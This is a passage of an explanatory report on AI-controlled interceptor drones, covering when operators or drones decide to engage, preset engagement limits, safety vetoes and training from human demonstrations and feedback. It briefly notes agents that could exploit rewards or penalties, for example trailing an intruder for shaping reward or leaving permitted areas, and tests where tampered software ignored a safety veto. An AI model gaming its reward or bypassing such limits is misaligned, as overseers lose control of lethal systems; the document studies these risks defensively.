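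Drones perform better when trained against a wider range of opponents. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained pursuers and evaders in three ways and scored each method by its win rate in its weaker role. Training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27. Training against all earlier opponents equally scored 0.40, and adding extra practice against the difficult ones raised this to 0.59. In real flights with 40-gram drones, the best pursuer caught its target in 27 of 31 attempts, although a motion-capture system supplied the positions that a real interceptor would have to work out from its own sensors.

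This is a large improvement, but the opponents in these tests had not trained specifically to beat the finished policy. The Go defences failed against opponents that had. Ordinary contests do not always reveal how well an agent will do against such an opponent. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, found that agents that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

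All this supports having people in the team, because they tend to make different mistakes from the drones. Even amateur Go players can learn to handle the ring positions that defeat KataGo. An operator might likewise notice that several intruders in a row have got through in the same odd way. But people can also be tricked, and an operator who isn't watching the right drone won't see the problem.

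### The case for automatic engagement

Armed forces have let machines engage targets for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, defends warships against missiles at short range. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to the UK Parliament, describes an automatic mode in which the gun detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Requiring a person to approve every engagement would prohibit this mode, so anyone who supports that requirement has to explain what the ship's crew should do instead.

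The same argument now applies to some drones. Russia's newer jet-powered models fly at 500 to 600 km/h, or roughly 140 to 170 metres per second, according to Euromaidan Press. Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). An operator who needs ten seconds to check a picture and approve would be too late.

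Large attacks make this worse. NV reports that Ukraine stopped 146 jet-powered drones in one daytime raid. If just fifteen of them approached one site together, an operator who spent ten seconds on each would need two and a half minutes. More operators would help, but the attacker can also send more drones.

Delay can kill people, just as a mistaken engagement can. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called the 20% that still get through "a bloody awful situation". If automatic engagement stopped even a few more of these drones, requiring human approval would also harm people.

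Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Watts argues that automation has turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, and that some lost track of how the system was choosing its targets. Approval from an operator in that position delays the response but adds very little judgement.

### Whether an airport is like a warship

Phalanx's automatic mode is acceptable largely because of where and when crews use it. Very few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The gun has a short range and there is usually little else nearby, so the crew can check what is in reach before turning on automatic mode. They have no time for anything slower during an attack, and they can turn the mode off once the danger has passed.

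Most of these conditions fail for drones guarding a civil airport in peacetime. Flying quickly towards the protected site is suspicious at sea, but every flight arriving at an airport does it. Size and a transponder signal distinguish an airliner from a small drone, but size won't distinguish a police drone from an attacker's. The system would have to stay on all year among mostly harmless aircraft, the situation in which the earlier example gave ten wrong engagements for every correct one. There is also less need for the system to decide alone, since typical small drones are often slow enough for an alert operator to look at a picture or make a call first.

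Mobility adds a problem that a gun fixed to a ship doesn't have. An interceptor that chases a target at 50 metres per second for a minute may end up three kilometres from where it started, over houses that nobody considered when they switched the system on. Designers can limit this by setting a boundary that the drone may not cross, but some intruders will then escape.

In wartime the same airport may be much more like the warship. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, and no hobbyist or police force flies anything like a jet-powered Shahed. A commander there could reasonably allow automatic engagement of very fast targets within a fixed area during an attack, and an hour later still require a person to approve engaging a slow quadcopter above the terminal.

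## Dividing decisions between operators and drones

People cannot watch every drone, and the drones should not decide everything, so a designer has to assign each decision in an engagement to a person, a drone agent or both. The choice depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and how much the decision requires context that the sensors miss. Steering in the last second of an interception leaves no time for a person to act and needs little context, so it goes to the drone agent. Deciding to engage is irreversible and needs a lot of context, so it should go to a person whenever there is time. Irreversible decisions that allow only a few seconds are hard to assign.

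### Who decides each step

In the earlier example, the defenders waited at the edge of the zone, flew as fast as the intruder and met it 300 metres out. If the intruder starts a kilometre away, as in the airport simulator, and flies at 10 metres per second, it reaches that point after 70 seconds. A defender needs 30 seconds to get there, so an operator who has to approve the launch has 40 seconds to decide.

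The designer can give the operator more time by changing the order of the steps. Following a drone does no harm, so software can send a defender without waiting for the operator's approval. If the defender meets the intruder early and stays alongside, the operator has almost the full 70 seconds and a close-up camera view. With drones that fly at 50 metres per second, the operator would have 14 seconds instead of 8.

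The table applies this to the airport. The simulator has no identification step and its agents cannot hold fire, so some rows cover what a real airport would have to add.

| Step | Time available | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Need for context | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the zone and setting the rules | Days | Yes, until an intruder comes | High | Commander |
| Detecting and tracking | One second per radar scan | Yes | Low | Software |
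| Sending a defender to follow | A few seconds | Partly | Low | Software; the operator can recall the defender |
| Identifying the object | Up to 70 seconds, shared with the decision to engage | Yes, until the engagement | High | Both: software suggests, the operator checks |
| Choosing which defender takes which intruder | A few seconds | While the defenders are close enough to switch | Medium | Software; the operator can change the choice |
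| Deciding to engage | Whatever is left of the 70 seconds | No | High | Operator |
| Flying the interception | Fractions of a second | Small errors only | Low | Drone agent |
| Calling off the engagement | Until the defender is in range | Not if an attacker then gets past | High | Operator or drone agent |
| Checking the damage | Minutes | Mostly | Medium | Both |

Either the operator or the agent can call off an engagement, but only the operator can start one. The agent should break off when it loses sight of the target or reaches the edge of its permitted area, because waiting for the operator to notice would take too long. This prevents some wrong engagements but lets a few more attackers through.

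Sending a defender to follow an intruder is only partly reversible because the defender takes time to return. One that has flown 500 metres in the wrong direction needs 50 seconds to get back, and another intruder can cover the same distance in that time. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, a simulated coastal defence in which no drone may launch until a person has authorised it. After the first observation, the software took 12 seconds on average to gather matching evidence from radar, a radio receiver and a camera. If the supervisor then takes 10 seconds to authorise a launch, an intruder flying at 6 metres per second has covered about 130 metres before a defender sets off.

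### Supervision, tactics and flying

In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the airport simulator, organise a defending team in three layers. In the supervision layer, a person overrides the layers below when necessary. The tactics layer assigns defenders to intruders. In the drone layer, each defender tracks and stops its assigned intruder.

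Each agent in the drone layer can have the same number of inputs and outputs whether there are 5 drones in the air or 150. It receives only the position of its assigned intruder relative to its own drone and chooses only a speed and a direction, which on a two-dimensional map means two inputs and two outputs. A single agent controlling 50 defenders against 100 intruders would need the relative positions of all 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 numbers, and would have to choose 50 speeds and 50 directions.

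The number of possible joint actions grows even faster. If each drone can only turn one way or the other, as in the airport simulator, n drones have 2ⁿ joint actions. Five drones have 32, and 50 drones have over a million billion, far more than any agent could try in training. With the layered design, engineers can train one small policy and copy it to every drone.

The difficulty moves up to the tactics layer, where the number of possible pairings still grows with the number of drones. There, Arabneydi and colleagues use a simple rule that sends defenders after the closest enemy. In a simulated attack, 50 defenders using this rule stopped 100 intruders. This one illustrated battle shows that the design can work with 150 drones, but not how often it does. Arabneydi and colleagues present the result as a success of human-AI collaboration, although the advice their agents received in training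 came from a hand-written algorithm and another trained agent.

A decoy attack exposed the rule's weakness. Three intruders approached five defenders, and the two closest to the restricted zone were decoys. The trained agents chased the wrong targets and the defence failed. When an operator helped, the defenders stopped the attack. But there were enough defenders to send one after each intruder, so a better assignment rule might have worked without an operator. Context would matter more with more decoys than defenders, because someone would have to work out which intruders to ignore.

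*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) gives a better rule, which assigns defenders according to how critical each attacker is and allows for errors in the sensor data. In one illustrated run, the defenders intercepted all ten attackers before any crossed the zone's hard boundary, even though the attackers departed from the flight paths the method assumes.

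The airport simulator also has three layers, but its top layer gives direction beforehand, whereas the supervisor in the other design overrides decisions that are going wrong. Islam and colleagues describe a Control Agent, which assigns targets to the drones, and above it a Command Agent, which marks areas of interest for the Control Agents. The Control Agent corresponds to the tactics layer, and its job can be done by a person or software. An operator has to notice a bad assignment among 50 drones before overriding it, but can mark the eastern approach as important with one order, without knowing what any single drone is doing. The plays that let one OFFSET commander direct about a hundred robots work in a similar way.

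The airport experiments tested neither of these higher-level agents. Operators set waypoints for individual drones, and with a single intruder there was very little to assign. The results are therefore about people working at the lowest layer, where helping takes the most time per drone.

### Limits set in advance

A jet-powered drone flying at 150 metres per second covers a kilometre in under seven seconds. No operator can look at a picture, ring the police and decide in that time, but a commander can make much of the decision an hour earlier by setting limits on what the system may engage. These limits are usually an area, a time window and a class of target, and the system may engage only targets that meet all three. For example, a commander whose airport is closed to flights might let the drones engage anything faster than 100 metres per second over the water to the east between 2:00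 and 2:30.

Weapons control orders also set how sure the defenders must be of an intruder's identity before engaging it. During a raid, a commander could order "weapons hold" over the terminal, where the drones would then normally need a superior's order to engage. The commander could also order "weapons tight" along the perimeter, allowing the drones to engage only intruders identified as hostile, and "weapons free" over the closed water, allowing them to engage anything not identified as friendly.

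Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander specifies the conditions and limits within which others may use this authority, depending on the threat level and the complexity of the engagements. The commander can delegate weapons control status down to the tactical level, where personnel are more likely to know about local flights, such as police aircraft operating that night.

Armed forces wrote these orders for people. Software needs a number in place of the words "identified as hostile", and the right number depends on how many harmless drones are about. In the earlier airport example, the software's label multiplied the odds that a drone was hostile by 99, but only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. A second, independent check of the same quality would multiply the odds by 99 again:

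(1 ÷ 1,000) × 99 × 99 ≈ 9.8

That is nearly ten to one, or a 91% chance that the drone is hostile. A third such check would raise the chance to 99.9%. In practice, the checks are rarely independent. A camera and a radio receiver may both mistake a police drone for an attacker's because the two drones are the same commercial model.

The limits also have to hold when an agent could score better by breaking them. In the airport simulator, the rewards for stopping the intruder and for letting it in differ by 2. If the designers added a penalty of 0.2 for leaving a permitted area, an agent that maximised its reward would leave whenever doing so raised its chance of stopping the intruder by more than 10 percentage points. *GURU* avoids such trade-offs by putting hard limits in a separate rules engine, which blocks any action that breaks one, however highly the learned model scores it.

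No commander can foresee everything that will meet the conditions. A friendly interceptor chasing a jet-powered drone over the water would meet the same conditions for speed, place and time. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* recommends airspace control to reduce friendly fire in crowded skies, but this works only for aircraft whose operators know the restrictions. Staff might also evacuate the terminal onto grass that the commander had marked as safe for falling wreckage. An enemy who learns the conditions can avoid meeting them by flying at 95 metres per second or waiting until 2:31.

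Limits can also be too strict. Borghoff and colleagues required a camera to confirm each threat, but their only camera for this had a fixed, narrow view. In all 40 runs where the intruder came from one of two directions outside that view, radar and radio detected it, but the camera never saw it, so no drone launched.

Time windows depend on a working clock, because a frozen clock would keep a window open. When Borghoff and colleagues froze the clock of a drone's safety board at a plausible time, the board similarly kept relying on sensors that had stopped reporting.

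### Approval, veto and preset limits

Software can rank threats and wait for approval, act unless the operator vetoes it, or act alone within preset limits. The best choice depends partly on the mix of attackers and other drones in the sky. In the earlier examples, the software flagged about ten harmless drones and one attacker in a year near an airport, and about 198 attackers and 0.2 friendly drones in a night of heavy attack. Suppose an operator answers in time for 80% of the flagged drones and always answers correctly.

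| | Approval | Veto | Preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, one year: flagged attackers not engaged | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Airport, one year: wrong engagements | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Heavy attack, one night: flagged attackers not engaged | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy attack, one night: wrong engagements | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The figures for preset limits assume that every flagged drone falls within them, although a well-drawn limit would exclude many of the harmless ones. At the airport, requiring approval instead of allowing a veto prevents two wrong engagements a year and lets one attacker through every five years. During the attack, it prevents about one wrong engagement every 25 such nights and lets 40 attackers through each night. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that one operator could answer 80% of about 200 requests in a night, which would be impossible if they came in waves.

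Software can be good at ranking targets. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Alessandro Palmas trained a policy to choose targets for four fixed weapons defending three zones, valued at 2, 5 and 10, against 50 drones. The policy received noisy positions and unreliable estimates of each drone's explosive power. For medium charges, the estimates were right only 40% of the time. Over 500 simulated attacks, damage averaged 40.7% of the maximum possible, compared with 52.1% under a hand-written rule that weighed explosive power, distance and zone value. The learned policy also kept the weapons on target 67% of the time, compared with 53% under the rule.

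Palmas intends the ranking for operators, who would approve or change it, but no operators took part. They would have struggled to keep up, because the policy can choose new targets at every tenth-of-a-second step of the simulation, and a drone flying straight to the centre of a zone arrives in about 4 to 20 seconds. An operator could at most approve a general priority, such as protecting the most valuable zone first, which amounts to a preset limit. The attackers also followed fixed paths and included no decoys, so the policy has not been tested against the kind of attack that defeated the closest-enemy rule.

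When there is time for it, human approval can stop errors that software cannot detect. Borghoff and colleagues fed their system forged radar, radio and camera observations of a drone that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat every time. A defender launched in all ten runs in which the supervisor authorised it, and in none of the ten in which the supervisor refused. The supervisor was a program with a preset answer, so this shows only that a refusal prevents a launch. A human operator shown the same forged data might well have approved it.

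Approval should also expire, because the situation changes. In this system, it applies to one target and lasts 15 seconds, and the evidence for the threat expires too. Defenders launched in every run when approval came up to ten seconds after the first confirmation, but in none when it came after 20, so an operator who spends 20 seconds calling the police has in effect refused. Even a valid approval can have unintended results. In an early version, the software reissued the mission to the nearest drone each time it reconfirmed the threat, until both drones converged on the same intruder and collided.

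People may also approve without checking properly, a tendency known as automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better ranking could therefore lead operators to check it less carefully. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), operators of US Patriot missiles had the final say on firing in 2003 and still shot down two friendly aircraft.

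When drones act unless the operator vetoes them, decisions the operator agrees with are not delayed, and the defence keeps working if the operator is busy. But the operator has to notice a mistake before the engagement. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants followed missions in which small drones acted autonomously and the system explained their decisions. Participants understood 62.5% of the situation correctly when the drone's decision was right, but only 23% when it was wrong. Five experts also accepted the wrong decision and believed that there was a person in the scene. The study concludes that the explanations made automation bias worse.

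A veto also has to work when the drone's control software fails. Borghoff and colleagues gave each drone an automatic safety board that vetoed commands when the drone came too close to an obstacle. When they tampered with the control software so that it ignored the veto, the drone hit a building in all ten runs. When a separate gate blocked the vetoed commands before they reached the autopilot, the drone stopped about six metres short of the building every time. An operator's cancel button also needs a path that is independent of the control software, or it will fail when that software does.

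Preset limits still work when there are only six seconds to act or no radio link, and they let a commander make decisions while no attack is under way. Drones can already act on what people prepare in advance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck a target with the help of a map drawn by people.

When drones act within preset limits, nobody checks the individual engagements, so a badly chosen limit causes the same mistake repeatedly. If a commander forgets that the police fly along the perimeter at night, an operator who has to approve each engagement will probably catch the error on the first patrol, but drones acting within preset limits could engage every patrol until somebody finds the wreckage. Short time windows reduce this risk because the commander has to review the limits before renewing them. However,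 a commander who renews the same order every half hour through many quiet nights may stop reviewing the limits.

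## Teaching drones with demonstrations and feedback

Preset limits restrict what a drone agent may do, but training determines how it behaves within them. An agent that learns alone in the airport simulator needs thousands of episodes to learn to intercept well. People can speed this up by showing it how to fly (demonstrations) or by judging what it does (feedback). Both methods also give people some influence over how the drones behave later, when nobody is watching each one.

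*Hiking up that HILL with Cogment-Verse* (Gottipati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to combine demonstrations and feedback for a team of five air-defence drones. The agents first learned from demonstrations by several non-experts, then trained by reinforcement learning. People could intervene or give feedback at any time during an episode, and the training software used this input to update the policy.

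### From a mouse click to a training example

A person gives a demonstration in the airport simulator by guessing where the intruder is heading and setting waypoints for the defenders. The simulator stores the flights in a database.

The agent can only turn left or right, so it cannot copy a waypoint. Software therefore converts each stored flight into state-action pairs. The state is the twelve distances the agent would have received at that moment, and the action is the turn the drone made. A waypoint 300 metres away takes 30 seconds to reach at 10 metres per second, so at one record per second a single click would produce 30 pairs. For reinforcement learning, each record also needs the reward and the state that followed.

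Some of the teacher's reasoning is lost in the conversion, because the teacher sees all five defenders on the map and the agent does not. Suppose the teacher sends a drone left in one episode because another defender is covering the right, then sends it right in the next because another defender is covering the left. If the twelve numbers are the same both times, the agent gets two contradictory examples.

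Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem with Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. In most games, a network trained only to imitate the human player could not fully predict the player's actions, even on the recordings it had trained on. They suggest that people may use information the agent does not receive.

Using a trained agent as the teacher avoids the conversion because the simulator can record exactly what the agent senses and does. Islam and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations from eleven people and 2,500 from an agent that already succeeded about 85% of the time.

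### Two memories and mixed batches

The learning algorithm stores individual steps in a memory and repeatedly trains on small random batches drawn from it. In the airport project, a batch has 64 steps and the memory of the agent's own experience holds 100,000. If 5,000 demonstrated steps shared a memory with 95,000 of the agent's own, an average batch would contain only about three demonstrated steps, and new experience would gradually overwrite the demonstrations.

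Islam and colleagues therefore keep demonstrations in a separate memory. They draw 30% of each batch (about 19 steps) from this memory and the other 70% from the agent's own experience.

The agent needs its own experience because demonstrations cover only some of the situations it will meet. A good pilot rarely falls far behind the intruder, so the demonstrations contain little about what to do there, but an inexperienced agent will fall behind often.

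In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, Verma and Acar (2022) trained two agents to aim cannons at descending spaceships. Each spaceship took 160 hits to destroy, so the agents had to fire at the same one. Agents trained only on human demonstrations failed to learn to cooperate. Agents trained on batches drawn half from demonstrations and half from their own play did better than agents that had no demonstrations.

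The exact proportion of demonstrations seems to matter less. Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between 30%, 50% and 70%. Hester and colleagues let the algorithm adjust the proportion by drawing steps more often when its estimates for them had been badly wrong. In the hardest games, the proportion of demonstrations rose during training because the agent kept reaching new screens where the human player's recordings were useful.

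### How the agent learns from a demonstrated turn

For both kinds of step, the algorithm updates its return estimates, Q(s, a). In its simplest form, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves with each update.

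Suppose the agent values a left turn at 0.5. It turns left, gets a reward of 0.02 for closing in on the intruder, and values its best next action at 0.6. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.614, which is 0.114 above the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.5114.

A neural network has no table of estimates to edit, so the algorithm instead adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, the method of Hester and colleagues that the airport project adapts, adds up four losses:

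J = J₁ + λ₁Jₙ + λ₂Jₑ + λ₃Jₛ

The λ values set how much the last three count. J₁ is the squared error of the one-step update, which in the example is 0.114², or about 0.013.

Jₙ does the same over n steps, and its target adds up the next n rewards before relying on an estimate. Hester and colleagues use n = 10. If a demonstrator stops the intruder on the tenth step from now, one-step updates pass the value of that success back one step at a time, but the ten-step target includes it at once, weighted by 0.99⁹, or about 0.91.

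Jₑ applies only to demonstrations and teaches the agent to prefer the expert's action:

Jₑ = max[Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, aₑ)

Here aₑ is the expert's action, and the maximum is over all actions. The margin is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for any other. If the agent values the expert's turn at 0.5 and the other turn at 0.7, adding the margins gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 and 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. The loss is the larger sum minus the value of the expert's turn, or 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. It falls to zero only when the agent values the expert's turn at least 0.8 more than the other, for example at 1.0 against 0.2.

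This loss is necessary because the demonstrations contain no evidence about actions nobody took. If the expert always turned left in some situation, the network's value for turning right is a guess that could easily be too high. The one-step update uses the highest value in the next situation, so it would spread an overestimate to earlier steps. Jₑ prevents this by pushing the value of turning right below that of turning left.

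Jₛ penalises large weights in the network, which makes the network less likely to memorise a small set of demonstrations. Hester and colleagues set the coefficient of this term, λ₃, to 0.00001, while the airport project sets it to 0, which removes the term.

A margin of 0.8 is very large for the airport task. The rewards for success and failure differ by 2, so if one wrong turn lowers the chance of success from 90% to 89%, the two turns should differ in value by only about 0.02, and the margin is 40 times that. In demonstrated situations, the network's values are therefore a compromise between accuracy and a strong preference for the expert's turn, with λ₂ setting the balance. This means they are not reliable estimates of the drone's chance of success.

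Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games, using recordings of one person playing each game between three and twelve times. The agent first trained on the recordings alone for 750,000 batches. Over its first million steps of play, it did better in 41 of the 42 games than an agent without demonstrations, which took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Hester and colleagues also removed losses one at a time in two games. The agent performed much worse at the start without the loss Jₑ, and nearly as badly without Jₙ.

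Demonstrations also helped in games where rewards are rare. In Pitfall, this method was the first to score above zero. Rewards are also rare in the airport task, though less so. Islam and colleagues skipped the training on demonstrations alone to keep their comparisons fair, so their agents learned from both memories from the start.

### Scores

People who cannot fly an interception well may still recognise a good one, so giving feedback takes less skill than giving a demonstration. The simplest form of feedback is a score. Verma and Acar had an observer hold down a key whenever the two cannons were cooperating, which added 1 to the agents' reward. Feedback during the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. Agents that received it for 30 games or more improved, and those that received it for 60 earned almost twice the average reward of agents without it.

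If training has to continue after people stop scoring, engineers can train a reward model, a second network that predicts what score the person would have given. This works only if the scores are consistent. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recorded scores from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games, for five minutes in one and ten minutes in each of the others. In the two longer games, the same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour.

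One explanation is that people's expectations rise. Someone may give a drone early in its training 0.6 for flying roughly towards the target, then 0.1 for the same behaviour eight minutes later. A model fitted to both scores will predict about 0.35, which reflects neither judgement.

Ji and Chen assume that a person's standard changes little within five seconds. They convert the ten scores from each five-second window into 45 pairwise comparisons. A pair counts as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward model then only has to learn which behaviour the person preferred at the time.

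To deal with differences between people, Ji and Chen train a separate model for each person, let the models vote on every comparison, and train a final model on the votes. Agents trained with this final model did better than agents trained on the raw scores. In the harder games, they also did better than agents trained with a detailed reward written by experts.

### Preferences

Engineers can also ask for comparisons directly, by showing a person two recordings and asking which is better. The usual model gives each recording a reward and converts the difference into a probability:

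P(A preferred to B) = exp(rₐ) ÷ [exp(rₐ) + exp(r_b)]

If the model gives recording A a reward of 1.0 and recording B a reward of 0.2, it predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice, so it is 0.37 if the person picks A and 1.17 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the rewards so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. The agent then trains on those rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning.

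*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) applied preference learning to drones. Hand-written rewards for acrobatic manoeuvres agreed with human judgements only 60.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The paper's method trains several reward models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. It reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for an earlier preference method. The policies also worked on a real 220-gram drone without further training.

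Merk and colleagues obtained the 88.4% figure using artificial preferences that always favoured the recording with the higher hand-written reward. Real people are less consistent, so the figure does not show how well the method learns from them.

In air defence, preferences would be most useful for teaching what the reward leaves out. Two flights may earn the same reward for stopping an intruder, even if one stops it above the terminal and the other above an empty field. Anyone comparing the recordings would prefer the second flight. An outright ban on engaging above the terminal still belongs in the hard limits.

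### Instructions as added rewards

A single score for a team of drones does not show which drone did well. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the effects of general feedback to a whole team are hard to predict, and proposes modelling how the agents' decisions depend on one another before choosing where to intervene.

A simpler way to address one agent is to name it. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to make salads together in a simulated kitchen. Training paused at most five times so that a person could watch a video and comment in ordinary language, for example that the red chef should be responsible for the onion. A language model identified which agent the comment was about and turned the comment into a reward, here for getting closer to the onion. An operator could similarly tell one drone to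 cover the eastern approach.

Each new reward starts with a modest weight. If the team then does better at the original task, the weight goes up, and otherwise it goes down. Comments also count for less as they age.

| How the team used comments | Average return |
|---|---|
| One round of comments, at the start | 43.1 |
| Several rounds, without sorting comments by agent | 45.3 |
| Several rounds, sorted by agent, fixed weights | 68.7 |
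| Several rounds, sorted by agent, adjusted weights | 102.7 |

These figures come from one kitchen and one recipe, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers. They suggest that a teacher should watch, comment and then watch again, because a comment at the start cannot address mistakes the agents have not yet made.

Wang and colleagues also tested false praise by telling the agents after every round that they had completed the task and had nothing to improve. These agents ended up performing only slightly worse than agents without feedback. Comments from a vision-language model helped little because they were vague, for example advising the agents to improve coordination. That model dates from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

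Adjusting the weights this way has a serious drawback for air defence. It judges every comment by the original reward, so it may also discard good advice about anything that reward omits. For example, if an operator tells the drones to keep away from the terminal, the drones may stop slightly fewer intruders. The software would then treat the instruction as bad advice and reduce its weight.

### Combining actions, memories and rewards

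Advice can enter the learning process at several points. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes advice that changes the reward, the agent's preferences among actions, its policy, or the action it finally takes. Arabneydi and colleagues' algorithm combines several of these kinds of advice in three steps.

In the first step, the agent collects experience. It explores with probability ε and otherwise follows its policy. When it explores, a person chooses the action with probability φ; otherwise, the agent adds random noise to its own choice. With ε at 0.5 and φ at 0.2, the agent follows its policy in 50% of steps, tries a random variation in 40% and takes the person's action in 10%. The designers reduce ε over time, so human actions become rarer as the agent improves. The person can also influence φ by choosing when to help.

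In step 2, the algorithm draws a batch of training examples from two memories, one holding the results of human actions and the other the results of the agent's actions. The designer sets the share that comes from the human memory, so a person might supply 10% of the actions but 30% of the training examples.

**Step 3: learning.** The person can add a reward of their own, r_h, to the target for the agent's value estimates:

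target = r + r_h + γ(1 − done) × Q(next situation, next action)

Here "done" is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise, so the agent expects no further reward after the end.

Because r_h counts towards the return, a badly chosen human reward can change the agent's goal. Suppose an operator gives 0.1 for every step in which the drone stays close to the intruder. Thirty steps are worth about 2.6 after discounting, but stopping the intruder at once ends the episode and earns only 1. The agent could learn to follow the intruder for as long as possible. The simulator's own shaping reward mostly avoids this problem, because a drone that backs away loses the reward it earned by getting closer.

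The agent in this algorithm has a second network for its policy, because it chooses a speed and a direction from a continuous range. The main part of that network's loss is

β × (−Q) + (1 − β) × (agent's action − recorded action)²

Minimising the first term trains the agent to choose actions with high estimated value (self-learning), while minimising the second trains it to copy the recorded action (imitation). β sets the balance between them, from imitation only at β = 0 to self-learning only at β = 1.

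Suppose the agent's estimates favour flying at 60% of full speed, the teacher flew at 100%, and the estimated value falls with the square of the distance from 60%. The loss is then lowest at a weighted average of the two speeds:

speed = β × 60% + (1 − β) × 100%

With β at 0.75, the agent flies at 70% of full speed. A designer can change β during training, for example by starting it near 0 while the agent's own estimates are poor and raising it as they improve.

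The formula that Arabneydi and colleagues print covers the whole batch, including steps from the agent's own memory, so its imitation term would make the agent copy its own earlier mistakes. Hester and colleagues avoid this by applying their margin loss only to demonstrations. Arabneydi and colleagues describe the drones as imitating when advice is available and learning on their own when it is not, which should have a similar effect.

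### Who should teach

Novices are good enough teachers for some purposes. Most of the people who gave demonstrations in the airport project had no experience with drones or defence, and on average they stopped the intruder in only 62% to 64% of episodes. An agent can still become better than its teachers if it also learns from rewards. In the Atari experiments, an agent trained this way beat the best demonstration in 14 of 42 games, whereas an agent trained only to imitate did worse than the human player in every game.

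It helps to give novices a task they can do. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most participants had never flown a drone. The researchers judged that learning all four controls of a simulated racing drone in 40 minutes would be too hard, so participants only steered and software handled the rest. Waypoints simplify the airport task in a similar way.

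Experts matter more for what the reward does not measure, such as how close to the terminal a drone should fly. Their time is scarce, so it makes sense for them to compare recordings and set rules while novices or trained agents demonstrate ordinary flying.

A trained agent can produce as many demonstrations as the engineers want, but drones that learn from them inherit its weaknesses. If the agent always fails against one route, none of its successful flights show how to counter that route. Islam and colleagues found that people flew longer, less efficient paths than the agent but used more of the map. They suggest that this wider coverage might help in difficult cases where trained agents fail.

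### How much advice to give

More demonstrations generally helped in the airport project, but they take time to collect. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on 30 to 40 episodes, or about a minute each. At that rate, one person would need about 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to give 10,000 demonstrations. When the project tested numbers that large, trained agents supplied the demonstrations.

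An agent can also rely too heavily on advice. When Arabneydi and colleagues trained agents entirely by imitation, the agents did poorly in new situations. The remedy is to let the agent also learn from its own experience, which does not require discarding any demonstrations.

Engineers can also learn more from each answer by asking about uncertain cases. Merk and colleagues chose a third of their comparisons from the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. Engineers can combine demonstrations with feedback, too. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used demonstrations to get the agent started and preferences to learn the reward.

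### Successes, failures and late feedback

Islam and colleagues kept only demonstrations in which the defenders won. This is sensible if the agent will imitate them, but it discards more than a third of the recordings, probably the most difficult ones. If, for example, teachers win 90% of easy episodes and 30% of hard ones, and fly equal numbers of each, three-quarters of the demonstrations kept will be easy ones.

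Even in a win, four of the five defenders may also have gone the wrong way while the fifth stopped the intruder, and the agent would learn to copy all five. One alternative is to keep the failed demonstrations but leave them out of the margin loss. The agent would still learn from the reward of −1 that they ended badly, but would not learn to prefer the moves that led to failure.

Late feedback can reward the wrong action. If a person reacts two seconds after a good turn, the drone has flown another 20 metres and may already be turning the other way. Verma and Acar slowed the game to give the observer time to react, and slowed it further after the first key press so that the observer could reconsider. They added a 1.5-second pause after each spaceship was destroyed, because the observer tended to keep holding the key. The observer could also freeze the game to rest.

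These remedies work in a simulator but not during a real attack. Engineers could instead record the flight and ask for scores afterwards, or estimate the usual delay and shift each score back by that amount. Comparing scores within a five-second window corrects for changing standards but not for delay, because every score in the window is late.

### Signs of bad teaching

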